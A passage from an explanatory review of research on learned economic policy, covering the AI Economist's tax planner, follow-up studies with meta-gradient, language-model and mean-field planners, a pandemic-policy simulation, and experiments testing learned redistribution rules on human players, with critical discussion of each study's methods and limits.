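The learned tax produced the highest average welfare on both measures in all six scenarios. Each open-map scenario had ten runs, and each of the others had five. Every difference from the other taxes was statistically significant except one, against the US tax on a divided map.

The comparison gave the Saez tax one advantage it wouldn't have in practice. Zheng and colleagues tried a range of elasticities in the simulation and used the best one for each scenario and welfare measure, which a real government couldn't do. In 2020, they had instead estimated the elasticity from simulated incomes and reported a 16% gain over the Saez tax in equality times productivity. Choosing the best elasticity probably explains part of the later drop to 12%, although they had also changed the simulation and the training.

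In another respect, the comparison favored the planner. The Saez formula maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, so it need not be the best tax for equality times productivity. The US tax often beat the Saez tax on that measure, especially with ten agents. In those cases, the planner's gain over the Saez tax overstates its gain over the best alternative.

The utilitarian percentages are also hard to interpret, because utility has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every agent's utility would not change the agents' behavior or the ranking of the taxes, but an 8% rise, from 100 to 108, would become a 4% rise, from 200 to 208. The ranking of the taxes is therefore more informative than the size of the percentage gap between them.

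### The learned schedule

US federal rates rise with income. The Saez rates mostly fell with income in Gather-Trade-Build because of the shape of its income distribution. The learned rates followed neither pattern, as the table shows for four agents on the open map.

| Income in coins | US rate | Learned rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9.7 | 10% | Rose during training |
| 9.7 to 39.5 | 12% | Among the lowest |
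| 39.5 to 84.2 | 22% | Among the highest |
| 84.2 to 160.7 | 24% | Among the highest |
| 160.7 to 204.1 | 32% | Among the lowest |
| 204.1 to 510.3 | 35% | Among the lowest |
| Above 510.3 | 37% | Stayed low during training |

Part of this pattern makes economic sense. An agent that earns 400 coins pays the high middle rates on 121 of them, and would pay those rates on the same 121 if it earned more. Its next coin is taxed at a low rate, so the high rates raise money from it without discouraging further work. Under the AI Economist's tax, at least 64% more yearly incomes fell between 204 and 510 coins than under the other taxes, and equality was at least 9% higher. The most skilled agent also transferred 46% more to the others through taxes and redistribution.

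Zheng and colleagues say they cannot intuitively explain the learned schedules as a whole, but the schedules were fairly consistent between runs. The median distance between two runs with the same scenario and welfare measure was 0.15, roughly equivalent to a difference of 6 percentage points in every bracket. Between different settings, it was 0.57, or about 22 points per bracket. On the divided map, the schedule also depended on where the agents were placed. When the two most skilled agents could reach both materials, the planner that optimized equality times productivity taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When they could reach only stone, it did the opposite.

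The researchers say that each schedule maximizes welfare in its own scenario, and they take these differences as evidence that the planner adapts. But the experiments show only that each schedule beat three alternatives. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a suboptimal policy without any sign of this. Agreement between runs doesn't rule this out, because all the runs used the same training method and could share the same error. The schedule also changed between versions of the study. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported a top rate higher than under either the US or the Saez tax. Few incomes reached the top bracket under the 2022 tax, so training probably provided little evidence about the right rate there.

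Sensitivity to small changes is a more serious problem for practical use. If moving two agents across a river reverses the order of the tax rates, a schedule learned on one map is a poor guide for another map, let alone for a country.

The planner can also change its rates every year in response to what it observes. This may contribute little, since Gasztowtt and colleagues later concluded that a single fixed schedule is enough in simulated economies of this kind.

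### Specialization and trade

Agents with low building skill learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build. Suppose a house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, which sell for 5 coins each. An agent that earns 12 coins per house gets only 2 coins more by building than by selling the materials. Building takes about 2 more units of labor than selling, and to an agent with 100 coins, the extra 2 coins are worth only 0.7 units of labor, so it sells. An agent that earns 25 coins per house keeps 15 after paying for the materials. It can buy them and build in three steps, whereas collecting them might take ten or more.

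Zheng and colleagues present this division of labor as emergent because no rule in the program assigns the jobs, but the map encourages it. On the open map with four agents, the least skilled agent starts in an area with only wood, the next in one with only stone, and the most skilled in one with neither.

Trade also spreads the effects of a tax to agents that don't pay it. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the two least skilled agents earned less, although their incomes never reached that bracket. The most skilled agent was buying fewer materials from them, at lower prices. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2020 experiments. The most skilled agent collected more of its own materials, bought fewer from the others and earned less from building under the Saez tax than under the learned tax.

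The researchers think these effects explain why their estimate of the elasticity differed from the value that worked best in the Saez formula. They estimated it as an economist might, by training agents under a range of flat taxes and measuring how total income varied with the share that agents kept, and got about 0.87. But the Saez tax produced the most welfare in the four-agent economy when they set the elasticity to about 3, which would reduce the tax rate in the example above from 26% to 9%.

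Their explanation is plausible but needs qualifying. The flat-tax estimate includes effects of trade, because the agents trained together at each rate and the researchers added up all their incomes, but it cannot show the effect of changing the rate in only one bracket. The Saez formula includes the income lost by agents in that bracket but omits the income their suppliers lose. A higher elasticity at least roughly compensates for this omission by lowering the recommended rates.

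The best-performing value of 3 therefore corrects the formula rather than measuring how strongly agents respond to taxes. It may also correct for other things the formula leaves out, such as income shifting, which a later section covers. High earners learned to concentrate their income in certain years to reduce their tax. Repeating the comparison without trade would show how much of the discrepancy trade explains.

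The discrepancy still matters outside the simulation, because economists who advise governments also estimate elasticities from observed incomes and tax rates. If a tax on one group substantially reduces the incomes of another, a formula that omits this effect can give the wrong rate even when the elasticity estimate is accurate.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their decisions when the policy changes. Suppose a builder has always bought 50 units of wood a year under a low tax. A forecaster who assumes the builder will keep buying 50 units will overestimate the revenue from a higher tax, because the builder will build less.

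Zheng and colleagues say that their method does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because the agents adapt their behavior as the tax policy changes. Inside the simulation, this is an advantage over traditional agent-based models, in which simulated people follow rules written by the researcher and often keep the same rules whatever the policy.

The agents' behavior depends on their utilities, skills and available actions, all of which the researchers chose, so the agents' response to a new tax is only as realistic as those choices. The researchers adjusted skills, labor costs and the curvature of utility until incomes under the US tax roughly matched the 2018 US income distribution, but a match under one tax does not show that the agents would respond realistically to another.

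In the one-step economy, for example, the elasticity is 0.4 with an exponent of 3.5 on hours, and 1 with an exponent of 2. With suitable wages, both versions would produce exactly the same incomes under a flat tax of 22%. If the tax then rose to 50%, incomes would fall by 16% in the first version and 36% in the second. A designer with data from only the 22% tax could not tell which version was right. The designer would also need evidence of how people respond when taxes change, which economists already find hard to get.

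The actions available to agents matter just as much. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build can move, gather, trade, build or do nothing. Their skill is fixed, so a high tax on skilled workers can't discourage anyone from getting an education. They also can't emigrate, hide income or lobby for a lower rate. Real people can respond to high taxes in these ways, so the simulation may understate the economic harm of high taxes on top earners.

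Economists also complain more generally that researchers who use simulations program the agents and then report what the agents do. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) calls the researcher "both judge and jury" for this reason. The objection is weaker when agents learn their strategies, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' simulation, but the researchers still set the agents' objectives and available actions.

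Tilbury (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy*, reaches a similar conclusion about the field. Agent-based economics has long had problems with heavy computing demands, representing agents, checking and interpreting its models, and results that vary from run to run. Tilbury argues that reinforcement learning helps only with representing agents. The AI Economist's tax schedules were similar across runs, so it did better on run-to-run variation than this suggests, but checking the model against reality remains unsolved.

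### Who the tax was tested on

The reported gains come from the last 3,000 episodes of each training run, so the planner was taxing the same agents it had trained with, on the same map and with the same set of skills. The comparison is fair because the agents under the rival taxes had also trained under those taxes. But the results don't show how the learned tax would work on a population the planner hadn't trained with. Ivanov and colleagues tested their contracts on newly trained agents. Zheng and colleagues did try a learned schedule on people in an online game in 2020, which a later section discusses.

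Because the agents share one network, their behavior varies less than one might expect from their number. If one agent finds a profitable response to a tax, the update also changes the network that controls the others. Agents in different situations can still behave differently, as their specialization shows. But two agents with the same skill, surroundings and history would respond to a tax in the same way, while real taxpayers in the same position often respond differently.

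It is also uncertain how close the agents came to their best responses. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the equilibria of an economy this complex. The agents count as rational in the sense that they trained for a long time to increase their utility. One could check this by training a single agent further, with the tax and all the other agents held fixed, and measuring how much its utility rises.

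### Rational agents and real taxpayers

Zheng and colleagues defend the use of rational agents as a benchmark, and add that rationality is a reasonable assumption for taxation because the stakes are high and people face the same decision repeatedly. The argument from repetition is weaker than it sounds, because a person might file 40 or 50 tax returns in a lifetime, whereas the simulated agents trained for about ten million tax years.

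*Can AI model economic choices?*, the Brookings think tank's commentary on the 2020 version, objects that such agents are "preternaturally rational". It also argues that an economy of wood, stone and houses is too simple to produce realistic behavior. A realistic version would need markets for jobs, housing, education and finance, among others, and agents with limits that made them act more like people.

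The researchers largely accept these points. They list the lack of real-world data, the small number of agents and the simple utilities among the weaknesses. Their follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), does not endorse its learned policies for real use either. Zheng and colleagues also expect the learned taxes to be harder to explain to the public than simpler ones. They warn that someone could design a larger version to increase inequality and present the result as the neutral output of an AI system.

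They argue for continuing because simulations let governments try out policies that would be too risky or unethical to test on people, in economies too complicated for existing theory. Brookings sees more promise in the learning agents than in the learned tax. The models that governments and think tanks now use can apply thousands of tax rules to large samples of real tax returns, but they rely on earlier research for how people respond. This works fairly well for small changes to existing taxes. For large changes there is little past behavior to go on, so agents that work out their own responses could be most useful there. The same lack of evidence would make it hardest to check whether those responses were realistic.

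## Re-runs, rival methods and larger simulated economies

Yang and colleagues built their own version of the AI Economist's black-box tax planner and compared it with MetaGrad, their meta-gradient planner, and with the US federal tax schedule. Each tax applied to four agents in Gather-Trade-Build, and the score was again equality times productivity. MetaGrad scored highest. The black-box planner had beaten the US schedule in the original study, but it did not do so here when training followed a curriculum that phased in taxes after the agents had learned to work without them.

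### Re-running the tax planner

Without a curriculum, MetaGrad beat both other taxes. Its rates were much higher than the US ones on the first 10 coins of income, relatively low on the next 30, and not much higher at the top. Equality was lower than under the US schedule, but agents gathered, traded and built more. Less skilled agents earned more than under the US schedule, both before and after redistribution, because they gained from the extra trade.

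With a curriculum, MetaGrad again beat the black-box planner, and it beat the US schedule in three of its four runs. In the other run, welfare dropped abruptly after about 150,000 episodes. The black-box planner reached high welfare near episode 25,000 but did not sustain it. It ended up taxing the three lowest brackets at more than 50%, and the least skilled agent collected no materials. Yang and colleagues think the sudden arrival of a planner may have destabilized training, and say the curriculum's extra settings are hard to tune.

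The two teams' learned schedules both have a low rate on the second bracket and no especially high rate at the top, but they differ on incomes between 39 and 84 coins. The original planner's rate on that bracket was among its highest, while in the one curriculum run that Yang and colleagues followed closely, MetaGrad's rate was much lower than the US schedule's.

The re-run is not an exact replication. Yang and colleagues worked from the published description, and several of their settings differed:

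- The map was 15×15 instead of 25×25.
- An episode lasted 100 steps instead of 1,000 but still had ten tax years, so agents had only ten steps a year in which to earn.
- The planner learned on the same time scale as the agents, whereas the original planner got a tenth as many updates.
- Training with taxes lasted 200,000 episodes, or 20 million steps. In the original, welfare began to improve only about 30 million steps after taxes started.

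The gap in training is smaller when counted in tax years (2 million against 10 million), but it may still explain the black-box planner's failure. The re-run therefore doesn't refute the original result, but it does suggest that the result depends on careful tuning. MetaGrad's win is also qualified by its access to the agents' policy parameters, which the black-box planner lacked.

### A language model as the planner

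Gasztowtt and colleagues concluded from three runs of Gather-Trade-Build that a fixed tax schedule is enough. When they replaced all of the black-box planner's observations with a fixed list of ones, it performed just as well. The planner therefore only has to find seven tax rates, one for each bracket, and there are simpler ways to search for them.

Their own method asks a language model for them. Each round has four steps:

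1. A prompt describes the problem, lists the policies tried so far with their results, and asks for the next one.
2. The language model replies with a set of tax rates or payments.
3. The agents, which are ordinary reinforcement learners, train under that policy for a fixed number of episodes, enough for their behavior to settle.
4. The experimenters measure the agents' total reward and add it to the prompt.

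The language model's parameters never change. Gasztowtt and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024 far weaker than today's best.

The main comparison used three social dilemmas. In Harvest, seven agents can pick apples faster than they grow back, and the planner sets a three-bracket tax based on how many apples an agent has picked in the last ten steps. Clean Up, a harsher version of Cleanup, also has seven agents. An agent gains 0.1 for an apple and loses 1 for cleaning, and the planner sets incentives for harvesting, cleaning and everything else. Contextual Escape Room has five agents and three levers, only one of which works in any episode. The table shows how many test steps each planner needed before its policy settled, and its payoff at that point, averaged over ten runs.

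| Planner | Harvest: steps, payoff | Clean Up: steps, payoff | Escape Room: steps, payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36,000, 46.4 | 90,000, 35.6 | 32, 25.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51,000, 44.4 | 89,000, 39.2 | 34, 24.4 |
| Black-box planner (AI Economist) | 984,000, 44.7 | 2,465,000, 43.9 | 5,050, 23.5 |
| Simple trial and error | 587,000, 44.0 | 2,003,000, 38.2 | 4,840, 24.0 |
| MetaGrad | Did not settle, 16.5 | Did not settle, 16.4 | Did not settle, 2.5 |

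In Harvest, GPT-4o mini tested each tax for three episodes of 1,000 steps and settled after about 12 taxes. The black-box planner tested nearly 1,000 taxes for one episode each. These counts exclude the episodes in which the agents adapted to each tax, but Gasztowtt and colleagues found the same overall pattern with those episodes included.

The language models did worse than the black-box planner in Clean Up. Good results there required a large payment for cleaning, about 2.75, but Gemini settled at around 2. Both models tended to avoid extreme values and make small changes to their earlier answers.

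Much of the models' speed came from prior knowledge. When the prompt left out the description of the game and asked only for numbers that maximize an unnamed function, performance fell significantly in all three games. Prior knowledge is an advantage if it is general economics. But researchers had published versions of all three games before the experiment, so the models may have read about them. An unfamiliar economy would be a harder test.

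The fourth row gives a reason for caution about the more elaborate methods. Its planner, an epsilon-greedy bandit, mostly repeats the policy with the highest payoff so far and occasionally tries another at random. It settled sooner than the black-box planner in every game and got a similar payoff in two of them. Rawat describes a similar result in monetary policy, where basic Q-learning did best in a 2025 comparison of nine algorithms for setting interest rates.

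MetaGrad's poor results are harder to interpret. Differentiating through long training takes a lot of computation, so its agents had only one episode to adapt to each policy, while the other planners' agents had many. In Harvest, some MetaGrad runs reached payoffs similar to the language models', but in others the planner raised the tax on the first few apples so high that agents stopped picking apples.

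Gasztowtt and colleagues did not test the language models on Gather-Trade-Build. In Harvest and Clean Up, they also reset the agents to the same pre-trained state before each new policy, which a government can't do because taxpayers remember the last tax.

### Inferring hidden traits

Another way to reduce the number of trials is to give the planner a model of the population to practice on. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, train such a model together with the planner. They designed it for agents with lasting differences that the planner cannot observe, such as building skill in Gather-Trade-Build.

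The method uses three networks besides the planner's own. The first estimates each agent's hidden trait from the full record of an episode. The second, the social world model, uses those estimates to predict what happens next under a given policy. These two train together, so the first network learns to make estimates that improve the second's predictions, without needing the true traits. Because the planner has to act before an episode is over, the third network learns to make the same estimates from the part of the episode observed so far. The planner then trains on a mix of real episodes and episodes generated by the world model.

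Zhang and colleagues tested this on three tasks, with three runs per method. In the first task, the planner chooses where to build five facilities so that agents with hidden preferences visit them as often as possible. With 32 agents, the new planner scored 6.62, compared with 6.55 for a black-box planner and 6.57 for Dreamer, a general method that also learns a model but does not infer traits. The new planner took about 275,000 training steps to reach 6.43, the final score of the weakest method. That was 22% fewer steps than the black-box planner needed and 9% fewer than Dreamer. The gains are modest, and the lead over Dreamer is smaller than the variation between runs.

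In the second task, four agents can each produce one hidden type of resource, and the planner regroups them into teams every ten steps. The new method again scored highest and learned fastest. It inferred most of the agents' types correctly, but was less accurate when its network trained on whole episodes than on the opening moves alone. Late in an episode, an agent's recent moves are enough to predict its next one, so prediction depends less on knowing the agent's type. The method can therefore predict moves well without having identified the types correctly.

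The third task was Gather-Trade-Build at its original size, with four agents and 1,000 steps. The new planner achieved about the same productivity as a black-box planner and significantly more equality. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with the US or Saez tax, so it is unclear how it would rank against the taxes in the original study. The theory behind the method assumes that an agent's behavior is fixed once its trait, its situation and the policy are known. But in the tax task the agents kept learning, so an agent with the same skill could respond differently to the same tax a million steps later.

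### TaxAI

Four or ten agents are a small sample of a society. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates up to 10,000 households. It is based on the Bewley-Aiyagari model, which economists use to study how households save when their earnings are uncertain and they can't fully insure against that risk.

The model has four kinds of participants. Households choose how long to work and what share of their money to save. A single firm represents all production and pays wages and returns on capital according to a standard formula. A financial intermediary turns savings into capital and government debt. The government taxes income, wealth and consumption, and decides how much to spend. For the income tax it chooses two numbers, τ and ξ, which give an income of i the marginal rate

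> 1 − (1 − τ) × i^(−ξ).

If τ is 0.2 and ξ is 0, everyone pays 20%. If ξ rises to 0.05, the marginal rate becomes 36% at an income of 100 and 43% at 1,000. The wealth tax has the same form. The government controls five numbers: two parameters for each of these two taxes and the share of output it spends. The consumption tax stays at 6.5%.

Mi and colleagues took the households' starting wealth from the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances and set the maximum working hours so that the households' ratio of wealth to income matched the survey's. As with the AI Economist, matching the data does not show how households would respond to taxes, because that response depends on parameters for the dislike of work and of risk, which Mi and colleagues assigned.

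They compared seven reinforcement-learning methods with two simpler approaches. The table shows some of the results for 100 households when the government's goal was welfare, the sum of the households' utilities.

| Method | Welfare | Years the economy lasted (maximum 300) | Output per person (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes, households act at random | 2.9 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Genetic algorithm, households follow a formula | 6.9 | 200 | 12 |
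| Independent learners | 1,036 | 163 | 8.4 |
| HATRPO (a separate policy for each agent) | 1,945 | 300 | 17 |
| Two-level mean-field learning | 3,722 | 293 | 2.8 |

Most of the jump from 7 to 3,722 may have nothing to do with taxes. Both the households and the government differ between rows, so the first row measures the effect of households acting at random at least as much as the effect of having no taxes. A simulation also ends early if inequality passes a limit, a household goes bankrupt, or consumption and government spending exceed output. The government's objective adds up welfare over the years, so a policy can score well by keeping the simulation running. A cleaner test would train the same kind of household under each tax, as Zheng and colleagues did.

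Learning had a less consistent advantage when the goal was output. With ten households, the genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of many candidate policies, produced five times as much output per person as the best learning method. With 100 households, it beat four of the seven learning methods. It returned no result for 1,000 or more households, and only two of the learning methods returned one for 10,000. In one of those two, all the households in a wealth group share a network, so the 10,000 households follow only three policies. TaxAI therefore has far more households than Gather-Trade-Build, but their responses are not necessarily much more varied. Mi and colleagues also report that some households learned to avoid tax, which a later section covers.

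### Planners for whole economies

Mean-field methods are the main way to simulate larger populations. Each household responds to the distribution of all households' situations and behavior, so the method doesn't track the effects between every pair of households. Computation grows in proportion to the number of households instead of its square.

Rawat describes a 2025 follow-up that used this approach in TaxAI with 1,000 households. The planner let the households adapt to a policy, improved the policy given their response, and repeated the cycle. Output per person was four times as high as under the Saez tax and nineteen times as high as under the 2022 US federal schedule. Economists would not expect a change in income tax to multiply a country's output by nineteen, so the result is better evidence about the simulator, or about how poorly the US schedule fits it, than about US taxes.

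Larger economies can also have several stable outcomes. Rawat reports that Curry and colleagues (2022) trained 100 workers, ten firms and a government together, and checked how close the agents were to equilibrium by training single agents further. In a version with foreign trade, the researchers found several equilibria of different kinds. The effect of a tax then depends on which equilibrium the population reaches, and reporting only the average over runs could hide this.

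### A simulation fitted to pandemic data

Zheng and colleagues wanted future simulations to use real data, and several of them, led by Trott, attempted this in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*. In its simulation, the agents are the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., and the planner is the federal government. Each state sets the strictness of its COVID-19 restrictions on a ten-level scale, and the planner pays every resident between $0 and $55 a day. The payments soften the economic damage of restrictions, which gives states a reason to be stricter.

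Every simulated government maximizes a weighted sum of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index, based on output. Trott and colleagues inferred the weights from the policies that real governments chose. They fitted the spread of the disease and unemployment to data from 2020, then checked the simulation against the first four months of 2021, when it accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths.

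Officials would have trouble explaining a neural network's decisions, so the researchers used log-linear policies. For each level of strictness, the policy adds up its inputs, such as infections and vaccinations, multiplied by learned weights. The higher the sum, the more likely it is to choose that level. All states share the weights, but each has its own general leaning toward strictness. Anyone can see from the weights how the policy works. It became stricter as infections rose and looser as recoveries and vaccinations increased. It also became looser simply because time had passed, and the researchers point out that a government might want to remove time as an input.

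Over ten runs, the learned policies raised federal welfare by an average of 4.7% compared with the real ones, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments were better off. The states imposed stricter rules at the start and relaxed them sooner, which led to far fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. The planner paid out $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. States benefit from federal payments, which helps explain why their gains were smaller. When the researchers quadrupled the federal weight on health relative to the economy, payments rose to $4.4 trillion.

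The comparison gave the learned policies the benefit of hindsight. They started in March 2020 but had trained in a simulator fitted to data from the whole year. Real governments had to act before anyone knew how the disease would spread. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the later data as a stand-in for expert knowledge.

The researchers also tested the trained policies, unchanged, on simulators with deliberate errors, in which infections and unemployment responded more or less strongly to restrictions than the data suggested. The learned policies still beat the real ones in most of these simulators, though not when both responses were strongly altered. However, the test overstates the learned policies' advantage because it replayed the real policies as recorded. The learned policies could react to changed conditions, and real governments would probably have reacted too if infections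 had fallen more slowly in 2020.

This simulation is also limited because only governments learn. The public responds to restrictions through fixed equations fitted to 2020 data, so a given level of strictness always has the same effect on infections, even if people are tired of the rules. The Lucas critique therefore applies to the public's response.

### Unfamiliar agents and simulators

The table compares the five studies. Its last column shows whether the researchers tested a finished policy on agents that the planner had not trained with.

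| Study | Agents | Planner | Runs | Compared with | Result | Unfamiliar agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4 | Meta-gradient | 4 | Black-box planner, US tax | Higher score than both; one run collapsed with a curriculum | No |
| Gasztowtt and colleagues | 5 or 7 | Language model | 10 | Black-box planner and others | At least 19 times fewer test steps; lower payoff in Clean Up | No |
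| Zhang and colleagues | 4 to 32 | Learned model with inferred traits | 3 | Black-box planner and others | 1% higher score with 32 agents; more equality in the tax task | New mixes of familiar types in two tasks |
| Mi and colleagues | 10 to 10,000 | Seven learning methods | Several | Genetic algorithm, no taxes | Much higher welfare, but with different households | No |
| Trott and colleagues | 51 governments | Black-box, log-linear | 10 | Actual policies | 4.7% higher federal welfare | No, but altered simulators |

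Zhang and colleagues came closest, because two of their tasks drew a new mix of hidden types in every episode, but all the types had appeared in the planner's training. None of the five studies trained new agents from scratch under a finished policy, as Ivanov and colleagues did with their contracts. That test would be easy to add, and it would show whether a tax works only on agents that learned alongside it.

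A simulator that someone else built is a harder test for a policy because it makes different assumptions about behavior. Rawat reports one such test, again from monetary policy. Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024) trained a central-bank planner in a model fitted to US data from 1987 to 2007, where its best rule reduced the bank's losses by 43% compared with standard rules. They then ran their learned rules in eleven other models of the economy, and inflation and output varied less than under the standard rules. For taxes, a similar test could rescale the brackets of a schedule learned in Gather-Trade-Build and apply the schedule to the households in TaxAI.

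## Tests of learned policies on human players

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues applied a tax schedule that the AI Economist had learned on simulated workers to people playing a version of Gather-Trade-Build. They did not retrain the planner. The players were US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Groups of four usually played four episodes in a row, one each under the learned tax, the Saez tax, the US federal tax and no tax, in random order. Each player received $5 plus a bonus that rose with final utility, for an average of $11.26 in about half an hour.

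### Adapting the tax game for people

The researchers had to change several things before people could play:

- They removed trading, because they found no trading interface that people could use easily.
- Moving and gathering cost no labor. To compensate, a house cost 15 units of labor instead of 10.
- An episode had 3,000 steps instead of 1,000 and lasted five minutes.
- The screen showed how many more houses it would pay to build in the current tax year.
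- People earned less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the bracket boundaries by three to keep all the brackets in use.
- The learned tax was a fixed schedule, whereas the planner in the simulation could change its rates every year.

They chose this schedule from several that had done at least as well as the other taxes in simulation. Its rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins (before the rescaling) were higher than those of the other taxes.

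In a first batch of 51 episodes with 58 players, the learned tax scored about as well on equality times productivity as the Saez and US taxes, and significantly better than no tax. In a second batch of 60 episodes with 51 players, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on average utility weighted toward players with fewer coins. Zheng and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only in charts.

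The learned tax's 16% lead over the Saez tax in the 2020 simulation disappeared when people played. The lack of trade may be part of the reason, because trade had helped to spread income under the learned tax. Some people also blocked others from reaching materials or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not done.

The statistics also need some caution. The researchers dropped 14 of 125 episodes because the group had produced fewer than 1,000 coins, often a sign that someone had lost their connection or never moved. But taxes affect output, so this rule could also have removed episodes in which a tax discouraged work. In the first batch, the researchers tested the differences player by player, but equality times productivity is a single number for the whole group, so four players in one episode do not provide four independent results.

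### A rule trained to win votes

The AI Economist trained on agents that maximize their own utility. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) instead trained a planner on behavioral clones, which are neural networks that imitate people, and gave it the goal of winning their votes.

In the game, four players each receive some coins every round and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. One player always receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Suppose those three receive 2 coins each and contribute everything, while the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins. The 11 coins grow to 17.6, which three standard rules would divide as follows.

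| Rule | Richer player gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of endowment contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so selfish players contribute nothing. Sharing by coins contributed returns 1.6 coins for each coin, so selfish players gain by contributing, but the richer player stays far ahead. Sharing by the fraction contributed favors the poorer players, but the richer player contributes 5 coins and gets back only 2.5.

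The researchers collected about 4,000 records of people playing the game and trained the clones to imitate how they played and voted. The planner then learned a rule that won as many of the clones' votes as possible. The researchers tried the rule on new people, added their data to the clones' training set, and repeated the process.

In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last paid block of rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference. The comparisons with the three standard rules involved 2,508 people.

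| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The learned rule also pays players mainly according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but it gives almost nothing to those who contribute less than about half. When all players had the same endowment, it won 64.5% of the vote against the standard rule it most resembles. In the most unequal conditions, where one player had 10 coins and the others had 2 or 4, it won 47.4%, which was not significantly different from 50%.

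To test whether reward-seeking learners can stand in for people, Koster and colleagues trained a second planner in the same way, except that its simulated players maximized their own earnings. They compared the two planners' rules in an experiment with 736 people. With equal endowments, people had no clear preference between the rules. With unequal endowments, the second planner paid out mostly to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone was worse off, including the poorer players. The planner trained on clones avoided this problem.

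The referees were 61 former players who practiced for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They responded too little to how much people contributed, and in particular rewarded poorer players too little for generous contributions. Another 244 people voted on the results. The referees had far less practice than the planner, but unlike the planner, they could take earlier rounds into account.

A majority vote is a questionable measure of success when three poorer players can outvote one richer player. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest adding protections to the planner's objective. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Saetra et al. (2022) object to the name Democratic AI because they consider the method essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include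 several Democratic AI researchers, concede that training on votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

### Sharing out a common pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a game in which a bad round does lasting damage, unlike the voting game, where endowments are the same every round. A pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the planner offers units from the pool to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, and the game ends if the pool runs out.

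To keep the pool full, the players must return 1/1.4, or 71%, of what they receive. Together they can then keep 57 units every round, or about 2,290 over 40 rounds. If they keep everything in the first round, they get 200 and the game ends. The planner's objective was to maximize the total the players kept.

The researchers trained the clones on 537 games played by people. Each clone received the information a player would see: the planner's current offers, what everyone returned in the previous round, and the size of the pool. It learned to predict what fraction of an offer a player would return. The researchers trained the planner only on clones, then had it manage the pool for 40 new groups of people. Another 120 groups played under three simpler rules.

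| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal offers | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| In proportion to units returned last round | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | 65% | 55% |

The paper is unclear about whether the last figure is a share of all the planner's games or just of those that lasted, but only the first reading gives a whole number of games (22 of 40).

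Equal offers let players keep everything at the others' expense, and the pool usually collapsed. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, and so could never contribute again. Often one player was left maintaining the pool alone. Players kept about 150% more in total under the learned planner than under the proportional rule, which did best of the other three. Inequality was also lower under the learned planner, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4.

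When the pool was low, the planner gave more to players who returned more. As the pool filled, its offers became larger and more equal. To confirm that its policy depended on the pool's size, the researchers gave it false readings of that size in games with clones. A reading 90% too low made it act much like the proportional rule, and a reading that was too high made its offers more equal. The planner also excluded players who returned too little, but typically only for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

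### The simple version

The researchers then wrote a rule that imitates this behavior. If R is the size of the pool, the rule is

> offer to a player = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's share of all units returned last round),
>
> where w = (R/200)^22.

The weight w sets how equal the offers are. The researchers tried a range of exponents on the clones, and 22 gave the highest total. The table shows what a player who returned nothing in the last round would receive.

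| Pool | Weight on equal offers | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

Players can return only whole units, so an offer below 1 effectively excludes the player who receives it. A player who keeps everything is therefore excluded until the others have nearly refilled the pool, and then receives enough to take part again.

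In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, the simple rule and the learned planner both produced higher total earnings than the proportional rule and did not differ significantly in this respect. The simple rule produced the least inequality. The researchers then trained new clones on 990 games, trained a new planner on those clones, and compared this planner with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. Groups under the new planner had higher total earnings but more inequality. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen group under the planner earned more than one under the simple rule about 61% of the time and was more unequal about 76% of the time.

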